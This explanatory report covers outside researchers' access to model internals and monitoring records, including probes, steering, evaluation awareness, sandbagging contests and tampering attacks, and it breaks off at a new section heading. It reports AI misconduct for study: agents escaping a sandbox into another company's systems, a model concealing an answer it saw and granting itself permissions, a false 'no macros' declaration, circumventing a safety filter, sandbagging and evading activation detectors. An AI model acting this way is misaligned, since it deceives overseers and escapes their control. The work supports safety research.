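# Giving AI safety researchers access to model internals and monitoring records: what it requires of developers

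## What access to a model's internals means and who asks for it

Access to a model's internals means being able to observe, and sometimes change, the numbers an AI model computes between receiving a prompt and returning an answer. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models rarely give outsiders this access. They keep the models on their own servers and sell access through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive text. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, write that gated release makes misuse easier to prevent and a model easier to sell, but leaves outside researchers without all the access they need to study it. Safety researchers also ask for records of what models did while people or other software were using them, a separate request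 that is often harder to define.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose an engineer types "Free up disk space on the test server" to an AI agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text. Software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units of text that a model handles. Short common words are usually one token each, while longer words are split into several. Bucknall and Trager give the example of "computation", which becomes "com", "put" and "ation". The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token.

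These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other positions in the text (the attention pattern shows how strongly each token draws on the others) and adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They may indicate whether the model represents the test server as a harmless practice machine or as one that somebody depends on. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on activations. To test whether the information affects the model's behaviour, they use steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a direction in the activations and observing whether the behaviour changes.

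After the last layer come the logits, one raw score for every token the model could write next. The softmax formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. With only two candidate tokens, scoring 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, and its probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next. The text shows only the tokens that were drawn. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand turns up about once in ten thousand draws, but anyone who can read the logits sees its score on the first run.

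Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the engineer's case, it might contain a plan to delete the audit logs because they are the largest files. The model then produces its final text or, if it is acting as an agent, a tool call, which here is the command to delete the logs. Customers typically see this last step, but developers often hide the chain of thought from them or replace it with a summary.

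A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer, so much of the debate over access is about ways to study a model without copying its weights. Gradients measure how a change in the weights, the activations or the input would change a chosen quantity. During training, that quantity is the model's error, and the developer uses the gradients to update the weights. A researcher may want to read the gradients without updating the weights. A tester playing the attacker would choose a different quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, and use the gradients to find changes to the prompt that lower it.

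Monitoring records are logs of prompts, reasoning, tool calls, outputs and monitor alerts from models used by customers or by the developer itself. For the engineer's request, they would contain the plan, the command, the server's reply and any alert. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and reasoning text. OpenAI's system has more layers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes come first, then reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript to decide whether a human should step in. An alert in the log may therefore depend on a reading of the model's activations, which someone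 who sees only the log cannot check.

### Black, grey and white boxes

The usual shorthand for how much an outsider sees comes from software testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a list of concrete permissions, some of whose terms are defined here. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved partway through training. A helpful-only model lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It is one kind of reduced-mitigation model, a version whose refusals or filters the developer has removed or weakened for testing. Classifiers are separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and a loss function is the quantity that training tries to reduce.

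| Depth of access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| None before release | Test only the commercial product, once it is out |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs before release; sample checkpoints; use a helpful-only model; read the raw chain of thought; switch the classifiers on and off |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune on data of the evaluator's choosing; change the sampling algorithm; read logits and log-probabilities; observe embeddings and some activations; see how the classifiers respond |
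| White-box | Read and change activations, gradients and logits in full; fine-tune with a custom loss function; inspect and test the classifiers apart from the model |

Charnock and colleagues include even the raw chain of thought in the black-box row, presumably because the model outputs it as text, although few customers ever see it unedited. "Black-box testing" could therefore mean anything from an afternoon using a chat window to access to unedited reasoning from a model with its filters off.

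Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) draw the lines differently in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They also allow some inner activations under grey-box access, but their summary of techniques lists both interpretability work (trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation) and fine-tuning as impossible at that level. Charnock and colleagues permit fine-tuning there. A bigger difference is that Casper and colleagues' white-box access lets the auditor copy the weights. They add a category called "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model indirectly but can't take the weights away. The white-box row in the table is very close to this category, because it includes no right to copy anything and Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers grant such access through an API or on the developers' own premises.

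*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives "white-box" yet another meaning, access to weights, training procedure and source code, typically without the training data. Bucknall and Trager avoid colour labels and sort access by what the researcher does: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals or modifying them. A fifth "meta" category covers training data, saved snapshots and other background. Their vocabulary seems safer, because an announcement of "white-box access" is hard to interpret without a list of the permissions.

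### Documents, data and people

Evaluators also ask for material outside the model. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access and include source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Charnock and colleagues sort this material into four groups (training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations) and grade access to each from minimal to comprehensive. For training data, minimal access is a list of topics the developer covered or excluded, and comprehensive access includes the dataset's composition and controlled queries of it. For internal evaluations, access ranges from bare assertions about what the company found to full reports with transcripts. They cite an example near the minimal end, in which OpenAI attested to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not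 contradict the company's own.

Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, a tester can run existing benchmarks and try obvious attacks, but usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones.

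In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues also ask for governance records, figures on how a company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. They argue that risk also comes from a company's hardware and practices, and can come from a model that no customer uses. Interviews are useful because employees "help you find your blind spots", as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

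Charnock and colleagues list four groups, none of which includes logs of what a model did in real use, which someone investigating an agent's past actions would need. They designed their scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator creates the situation.

### Who asks, and for what

The first group seeking access is a developer's own safety staff. Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, developers did most testing of proprietary and unreleased systems in-house and chose what to disclose. Staff access has since become the benchmark for outsiders' access. METR has argued, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that researchers running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.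 An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Access parity is the rule that outside evaluators get access equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators.

Evaluators who work by agreement with developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, do several jobs that require different kinds of access. METR's publications include tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviews of chapters in Anthropic's risk reports, and three-week attempts to defeat the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing before release requires access to the model, preferably with its refusals turned off. Reviewing a risk report relies on documents and on people who can answer questions about them, and attacking a monitoring system requires access to at least the monitors.

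Incident investigation became a higher priority in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the sandbox meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month METR set out the questions an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might require. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint, shortly before release, could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model may do harm while only the developer is using it, and that much depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment. Testers also have reason to want the chain of thought and the activations along with the answers, because a model may behave differently when it recognises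 that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or may deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

Governments ask for access through specialised institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart. The American team got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In testing the product's defences, the team later found two security flaws that it could combine into an attack that succeeded about 50% of the time. The British institute has received full chains of thought from OpenAI. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to process that reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute said the restriction made its evaluations less effective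 and harder to compare.

Academics have the weakest bargaining position, though in some fields they want the most access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes giving universities privileged access to industry models so that people with no stake in a model, including social scientists and ethicists, can examine it. The access academics need varies widely by field. From a survey of published papers and interviews with researchers, Bucknall and Trager concluded that most evaluation work at the time needed only prompts and outputs, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research often required both reading and modifying internals. Some researchers had abandoned projects because they could not get access to a suitable model.

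### Studying a model and using one

Some outside safety researchers want a frontier model simply to work faster. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, argues for giving them one. Its author guesses that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and worries that this gap will matter more as models speed up research, leaving an outside group with an old model behind however many people it hires. The estimates are one person's and rely on an aggressive forecast of AI progress, but the need is clear enough. Such a group wants the newest model at a price it can afford, with high usage limits and few refusals, and has no particular use for activations or gradients.

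A reply to the post distinguishes this from studying models, for which the useful permissions are fine-tuning, viewing the internals, and prefilling, where the researcher writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. If recollections in the same discussion are right, OpenAI gave outsiders fairly free access to the base version of GPT-4, from before the training that turns a model into an assistant, but most didn't care for it because it was much less useful than the finished product. A researcher studying what that training changes, however, would want the base version.

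Safeguards get in the way of both groups. One commenter reported that filters against cyberattacks had become a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI systems, and another reported that a chat about strategy documents had been blocked. A contract can also lift the safeguards for one purpose but not the other. For example, an agreement that covers a few weeks of testing might not let the evaluator use the model for its own research. When somebody pointed out that METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, the post's author replied that this might mean access to study the model or access to use it.

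### From structured access to the case against black-box audits

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave a name to the middle way between publishing a model and withholding it. Shevlane proposed that developers offer controlled, arm's-length use of their systems, mostly through cloud services, and stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the software. The aim was to prevent dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while still letting people use the safe ones.

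To give researchers the minimum access they need, Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" for people whom a developer has reason to trust. It would offer more information about the model, readable logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, versions that stay available after newer ones appear, and families of related models that differ in size or training. This core list omits activations, although the interpretability researchers they interviewed needed them. Interpretability was young in 2023, and the interviewees disagreed about how far it would progress. Bucknall and Trager noted that access to sensitive internals might become increasingly important if interpretability produced reliable tests.

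Practice at the time fell well short of even this modest list. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let ARC Evals, the group that became METR that December, test several early versions. The testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, whose improvements, such as handling longer texts, were relevant to the abilities they were testing for. OpenAI conceded in its documentation that judging the risks reliably would require experiments on the final model, with fine-tuning by the testers. The group also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the company. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to describe GPT-4 or Claude as models it had audited.

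In January 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor who sees only outputs must guess which prompts matter, and the results depend on those guesses. The auditor also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. And a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that auditors who claim more scrutiny need more access.

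Casper and colleagues report that Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more measured case for black-box access. It defends such access as the minimum any audit should have, because it yields evidence about the specific system, works whatever the system's internal design, and shows the behaviour users would meet. It also notes that each stronger form of access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which fairly describes what worries developers. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be the minimum for any audit and still not be enough for a rigorous one, as Casper and colleagues argue.

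By late 2026 the debate was about how closely an outsider's access should resemble an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October, and a month later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR gets checkpoints and monitoring records from one large training run, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyses model internals. Several researchers told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

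## What internal access reveals that testing outputs does not

The case for giving evaluators more than prompts and answers rests on the claim that a model's internals hold evidence missing from its text. There are now enough experiments to test this claim, and they support a narrower version than advocates usually put forward. Activations do carry information that never appears in the text. But some of the best-known results required only access to the raw reasoning or permission to fine-tune the model, and researchers still have no dependable way to confirm what a reading of activations means.

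### How a probe works

To build a probe, a researcher collects two sets of texts that ideally differ in one respect. For evaluation awareness, one set might present situations as tests, and the other might present the same situations without saying so. The researcher runs every text through the model and saves the activations h at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over several. The simplest probe subtracts one set's average from the other's, which gives a direction v. Logistic regression, a common alternative, fits a direction w and an offset b so that

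p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes out close to 1 on the first set and close to 0 on the second. Reading the probe on new text takes about one multiplication per number in h, so a developer could plausibly run it on everything a model writes.

The result is a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Papers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms are kept low. Its probe for falsification reached 0.979, but at a threshold where 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, it caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. On a service handling a million neutral turns a day, the 1%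 threshold would still produce 10,000 false alarms a day while missing about four in five runs that contained falsification.

The agents in the same experiment ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers got the activations by replaying the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, another company's model. Whatever the probe detected was therefore already in Gemini's text. An auditor with full transcripts and an open model could do the same without access to Gemini's activations.

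Probes for evaluation awareness usually read the model under test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a probe built on a simple yes-or-no question about whether the model was being tested generalised well, which suggests that models encode this distinction fairly simply in their early layers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on six open-weight models separated benchmark questions from real chat prompts with a peak AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers.

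That gap, the kind of result advocates of internal access point to, could arise simply because the probe recognises exam questions. The benchmark questions included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the chat prompts came from logs of ordinary conversations. A probe that only recognised exam questions would score well whether or not the model represented anything about its own situation. In the one model family that the researchers followed through training, the direction was already present in the base model, before it had learned to act as an assistant, which is also consistent with this explanation.

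### Steering as a test of cause

A probe can show that activations differ between two kinds of prompt without showing that the difference affects what the model does. To find that out, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever v represents and a negative α suppresses it. The researcher then samples many answers with and without the change and compares them. The change has to be small enough for the text to stay coherent. The experiment also needs a control, because changing activations in any direction might change behaviour. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report a developer publishes about a new model) describes steering with irrelevant directions for comparison, such as one for the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

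In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering along the probe's direction added between 0.2 and 1.5 points, on a scale of 0 to 3, to the judge's score for talk of being tested. So the direction has some causal connection to what the models write about testing, which the probe scores alone could not establish.

Steering can also mislead evaluators. Anthropic's researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. People label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for credentials it had no right to, and the researchers steered along a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model attempted the task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying it also reduced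 the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic guesses that the feature represents both the risky act and the fact that it is regarded as bad. An evaluator who tried only one direction and one strength could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its builder thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without researchers specifying a question in advance. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

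1. The activation verbaliser receives a single activation h, inserted into a fixed prompt where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a short description z.
2. The activation reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training reduces the average error, L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, earning more reward the smaller the error.

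The researchers measured quality by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for a system that always guesses the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The verbaliser produced nonsense when trained from scratch, so the researchers first trained both halves of the system on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

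This procedure does not reward a description for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that more training did not lower it. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Researchers can check claims about the input against its text, but they have nothing comparable for checking a claim about what the model "believes". The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

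The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence to confirm them. In one test, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate technique, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also supported this explanation.

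The computation required also limits the method. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than around ten thousand tokens of a transcript. Agents' transcripts are often longer, so someone has to choose which parts to cover.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, test results overstate how well it will behave in use. The most direct measurements come from a joint Apollo Research and OpenAI project on o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), o3 took covert actions 13.2% of the time when its reasoning mentioned being evaluated, and 24.2% once the researchers had removed that reasoning. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.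 The two starting rates presumably differ because they come from different sets of cases.

Apollo Research uses this result to argue for white-box access, but the experiment did not involve the model's activations. It required seeing the unedited chain of thought, changing it, and letting the model continue from there. Standard black-box access doesn't allow this, as Apollo Research points out, but it is still a far smaller request than access to activations. Permission to edit the chain of thought is easy to overlook. The access list by Charnock and colleagues includes viewing the raw chain of thought but not editing it.

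Editing can only remove awareness that the model has written down. For the unwritten kind, the main evidence is from Mythos Preview. Apollo Research quotes rates of 6.5% for unverbalised awareness and 0.8% for verbalised, and it is easy to misread them as shares of all conversations or all tests. They are shares of turns, meaning single responses by the model, in automated audits where another AI system plays out scenarios with it. A judge model had first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In what remained, Anthropic found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness of some kind in 7.6%. (The two rates that Apollo Research quotes add up to 7.3%. Turns that both the text and the verbaliser flagged probably make up the rest.)

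The measured rate depends on the unit counted. Unverbalised awareness appeared in 28.7% of the separate conversations within the audits and in a majority of full investigations, although some of those investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation openly. As a control, Anthropic ran the same measurement on 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, its programming agent. About 0.3% of roughly 2,700 turns showed unverbalised awareness, and none showed the verbalised kind. But everyday coding is milder than audit scenarios full of shutdown threats and criminal schemes, and Anthropic concedes that real high-stakes use might produce more false readings.

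In one flagged case, the model was playing a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to help a user buy weapons-grade uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser's description of its activations identified the exchange as a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. Anthropic also built a conventional probe for evaluation awareness and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser. The two methods agreed on some transcripts, including this one, but nobody knows which to trust when they disagree.

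Researchers can use steering to test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed three directions in an early version of Mythos Preview, representing recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. In the audits, the model talked less about being tested and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Cooperation with human misuse increased most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 without steering. Earlier tests on Opus 4.6 with the same general method had also found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour.

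These are the best experiments on the question, and they suggest that awareness of being tested improved the audit scores somewhat but wasn't preventing any drastic misbehavior. The random controls make it less likely that any change to the model's activations would have had the same effect. But they don't rule out that the directions also represented a general wariness of suspicious requests. If they did, suppressing those directions would make a model more compliant regardless of what it represented about tests.

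With no ground truth for whether a model is aware of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect that awareness and checked whether the verbaliser's readings followed. On Opus 4.6, readings were higher on evaluations than in ordinary use, and steering raised and lowered them. They were equal or lower when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more natural, though some of those differences were within noise. The verbaliser flagged more than 5% of transcripts for test awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. But in a scenario that offers the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the verbaliser flagged fewer transcripts than a plain reading of the text did, apparently because the researchers sampled only fifty tokens from each response. They recommend using the readings to compare conditions, not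 to estimate how often a model "believes" it is in a test.

A much easier alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work too, but object that asking could lead the model to draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and that the answer depends on the model's honesty. Both objections are reasonable, but a direct comparison of asking and verbalising would be more useful.

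### Finding a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) compared levels of access in an early experiment. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only query the model. But the successful teams had the model's training data as well as its weights, so the experiment can't separate the value of seeing activations from the value of searching the documents from which the model learned its objective.

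Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later separated the effect of access to internals from that of access to training data, using AI agents in place of human teams. The agents investigated the same kind of model, a small Claude trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, which scores answers during training. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws. Agents with a verbaliser could do so without any training data. The researchers write that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access". Sparse autoencoders, the older way of reading internals, didn't reliably help.

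So activations can reveal a hidden objective without the data, with some qualifications. The researchers trained the verbaliser from the target's own weights, which requires much more access than reading some activations. They worked at a layer where earlier research had already located the relevant feature, and a verbaliser for a later layer identified individual quirks of the model but not the reward-model flaws behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to examine. The researchers also adjusted the automatic grader, which had been giving too little credit to evidence from internals. The adjustment may well have been fair, but it makes the win rates somewhat less independent of the method being tested.

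Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the fictitious study, found it almost at once, and adding a verbaliser didn't help them further. Similarly, when some kinds of misbehaviour increased during the later stages of training Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers couldn't trace the change to particular internal representations. In some cases they found the cause with a simple text search of the training data. An evaluator who has to choose between activations and controlled queries of the training data might do better with the queries, at least when trying to find where a behaviour came from.

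### The sandbagging contest

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative comparison of methods, and also the one in which they all look weakest. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which would deliberately underperform, and a blue team tried to identify which ones. Each sandbagging model did worse unless its prompt contained a secret password, so the organisers could verify that it had the ability it was hiding. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, which could mislead a blue team that took any strange behaviour as a sign of sandbagging.

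In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had 80 more hours and was also allowed to fine-tune on up to sixteen worked examples. The percentages below are the team's overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
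| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with switches between languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small public model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Its first report recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence, but the team did poorly even without counting them.

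Black-box methods misled the team most. Cedar had learned to copy a weaker model's full probability distribution over tokens, so its mistakes looked like that model's genuine mistakes. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability also improved the performance of harmless models, and random prompts sometimes helped as much as sensible ones. Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the team also had as a trusted reference, but the team still found Yew's behaviour suspicious because it expected a bigger model to do better. In an easier practice round, where the models had no imitation training or distracting habits, reading transcripts had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

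The blue team trained probes on examples of a model playing honest and dishonest characters. The probes correctly gave Cedar higher deception scores across many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. That distrust was justified on other models. Double negatives triggered the probes on Baobab and Oak. One probe gave Oak no higher a deception score when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't, and the team discarded that probe because of its own validation results. Maple's scores suggested deception only because the team had calibrated the probes on a small sample of ordinary chats, and the effect disappeared with a larger and more varied sample.

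Fine-tuning worked best. The team trained each suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task. This revealed that Cedar had been hiding its ability. The same treatment would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying it. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, which kept it under suspicion. This may be partly because the team kept whichever round of training gave the largest gain, and picking the best of many noisy scores inflates every model's gain.

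Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since the score after fine-tuning matters more than the reason for the earlier score. Detection matters for finding out whether a model or a developer has been hiding something.

The contest doesn't cleanly measure the value of each level of access. The same team played both phases, had the weights throughout, and got more time as well as more permissions in the second phase. The sandbaggers were also artificial. The red team had trained the behaviour in directly, so the models' reasoning text contained no scheming. A real sandbagger that reasoned about its strategy might be easier to catch by reading that reasoning, or harder to catch if it resisted the training.

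### Tampering as a measurement

Fine-tuning can also test whether a safeguard has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) compared ordinary prompt-based attacks with attacks that alter a model's weights or activations. It tested both kinds of attack on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to delete a body of knowledge, and on models with other safety training. Fine-tuning reversed state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. That is very little training for learning a difficult subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge had presumably survived.

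Testing a model by tampering with its internals is useful even when customers can't access its weights. Che and colleagues found that the success of some tampering attacks predicted the success of held-out prompt attacks and gave conservative estimates of it. If tampering can't extract an ability, a future jailbreak probably can't either. Testing with prompts alone doesn't provide this safety margin because it covers only attacks the tester already knows.

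This measurement tends to overestimate a model's hidden abilities, because fine-tuning can teach new abilities as well as uncover existing ones. Oak gained 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from its password. Tampering can also damage a model, so that it stops refusing dangerous questions but answers them less well. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of such attacks, therefore scores a tampered model on general ability as well as on refusals.

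Much of this doesn't require access to the internals. To fine-tune a model, an evaluator has to submit training examples and query the result, which a developer can allow without revealing the model's activations. Attacks on activations do require deeper access, and Charnock and colleagues argue that these attacks reveal weaknesses that prompting misses.

### What a transcript already shows

Several of the most striking accounts of misconduct by Anthropic's Mythos Preview include evidence from the model's internals, but readers of the raw transcripts could have caught the misconduct without it. In one episode, an earlier version of the model accidentally saw the answer to a task after being told not to look at the records containing it. It submitted the answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly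 tight". In another episode, it gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and called its own method sneaky.

The activations gave evidence about intent. In the first episode, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that the exposure was an accident and that the model then decided to hide it. In the second, the model designed its exploit to erase itself and left a comment saying this would keep later file comparisons tidy. Features for concealment were active as it wrote, but someone reading only the transcript might have accepted the comment.

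In a case from training, the model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. It wrote nothing about why. The verbaliser's descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a checker. A careful reader could have found the false declaration in the script, but the apparent motive appeared only in the activations. Anthropic did not test whether that internal reasoning affected what the model did.

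Internal evidence about a model's intent can conflict, however. When a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a way around it. Features for secrecy and policy violation became active, which looks like evidence of bad intent. But the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. To reconcile the two, Anthropic proposes that the features track circumvention whether or not the model represents it as wrong. That may be correct, but an outside evaluator with access only to the features would have judged the model more harshly.

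How much activations add will also depend on how readable a model's reasoning stays. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than its predecessors', with more jargon.

### Whether training can hide the signal

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that direct inspection can reveal harmful capabilities independently of how a model is deployed. Apollo Research holds that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than it suppresses output text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* gives this some support. It followed one model family through training and found that the activation direction separating tests from real use hardly changed between the later stages, though ordinary training had no particular reason to change it.

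Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to evade detectors that read their activations. They therefore barred their red team from training against such detectors, so that it would represent a developer who keeps them out of the training process. The red team still confused the probes by training in habits, such as double negatives, that it had already seen trigger deception probes in other models. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe flagged it, the training could remove the problem or leave it in a form the probe can't detect, and the probe's score would be the same in both cases.

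An evaluator who relies on a probe therefore needs to know whether the developer used that probe, or a similar one, in training. The evaluator can learn this from training records or the people who ran the training, but not from activations. Probes also need to be validated again when the checkpoint changes. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed over the later stages of training, and it ran its steering tests for evaluation awareness on an early version, not the model it released.

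## What a developer must build to provide it

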